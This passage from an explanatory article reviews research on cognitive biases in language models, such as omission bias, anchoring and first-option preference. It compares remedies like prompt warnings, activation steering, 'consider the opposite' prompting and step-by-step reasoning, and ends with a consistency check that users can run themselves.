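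This argument is persuasive for omission bias, where people disagree about the right standard. It is less persuasive for framing, because a model can give the same answer about a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate without anyone deciding which answer is right. Dentella and colleagues also suggest that people are unlikely to acquire cognitive biases through exposure, because such biases are inherent in human thinking. However, Glickman and Sharot's participants did become more biased through exposure, at least during the experiment.

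### Warnings, second thoughts and steering

The cheapest remedy is to warn the model in the prompt. *CogBias* tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and also tried changing the internal activity of the two open models. The latter method, called activation steering, works as follows:

1. Give the model many pairs of prompts, one telling it to trust a heuristic and the other telling it not to.
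2. Record the numbers inside one layer for each prompt, and subtract the average for the second kind from the average for the first. The result is a direction, v.
3. When the model answers new questions, replace that layer's numbers h with h − αv, where α sets the strength.

The table compares the two remedies. A positive number in the second column means the warning helped. The last column is the average change in Qwen's scores on 25 tests of other abilities, such as medical knowledge and reasoning.

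| Kind of bias | Effect of a warning (points) | Reduction in bias from steering | Cost of steering for Qwen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as anchoring | −4.4 | 27.9% | −19.0 |
| Effects of how information is presented | −1.1 | 28.4% | −10.8 |
| Social stereotypes | +5.9 | 29.7% | −0.3 |
| Choosing the first option listed | +40.5 | 26.0% | −1.1 |

Warnings greatly reduced the tendency to choose the first option but made judgement biases slightly worse. The judgement score is how often an answer matches the one given without the biasing detail, so a warning that changed the answer for a good reason would also lower it. More specific prompts may help more than a general warning. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a study of 45 models, found that detailed prompts reduced susceptibility in most cases, by 14.9% at best.

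Steering lowered Llama's scores on the other tests by less than one point, but Qwen did much worse on those tests when the steering targeted judgement biases. It is also doubtful that steering removes a specific bias. The learned directions did only 1.6% better than random ones at reducing bias, and a direction learned from one kind of bias worked about equally well on the others. Pushing the model's activity in almost any direction may simply weaken its tendencies, including useful ones. Companies that use a closed model can't steer it, because they have no access to its internal activity.

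Asking a model to reconsider its answer can make its bias worse. In 1984, psychologists proposed correcting people's social judgements by having them "consider the opposite", which means arguing against their first answer. When Lee and colleagues had models do this, omission bias increased on average. It also increased when they told the models to imagine the reversed version of the question. They suggest that a model often starts with "do nothing" when a question is hard, then uses the extra reasoning to justify that answer.

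Omission bias fell when models reasoned before answering, or when they stated a moral principle in one sentence and then applied it. Their answers also became more consistent, but "yes" to both questions became more common, so some of the omission bias had turned into action bias. Kraishan found, however, that reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring and that restating the anchor helped only slightly. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that even when a remedy works in one context, biases often return in another.

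A user can also adapt the researchers' test by asking the question twice in separate conversations, once with each option as the default. If the model advises doing nothing both times, its advice depends on the default, and the user knows not to rely on it. This method gives no usable advice when the answers conflict, which in Lee and colleagues' test would happen about 16% of the time for the larger Llama and 56% for the smaller Gemma. It also can't detect an error that the model makes both times, such as preferring the wrong treatment however the user describes it.
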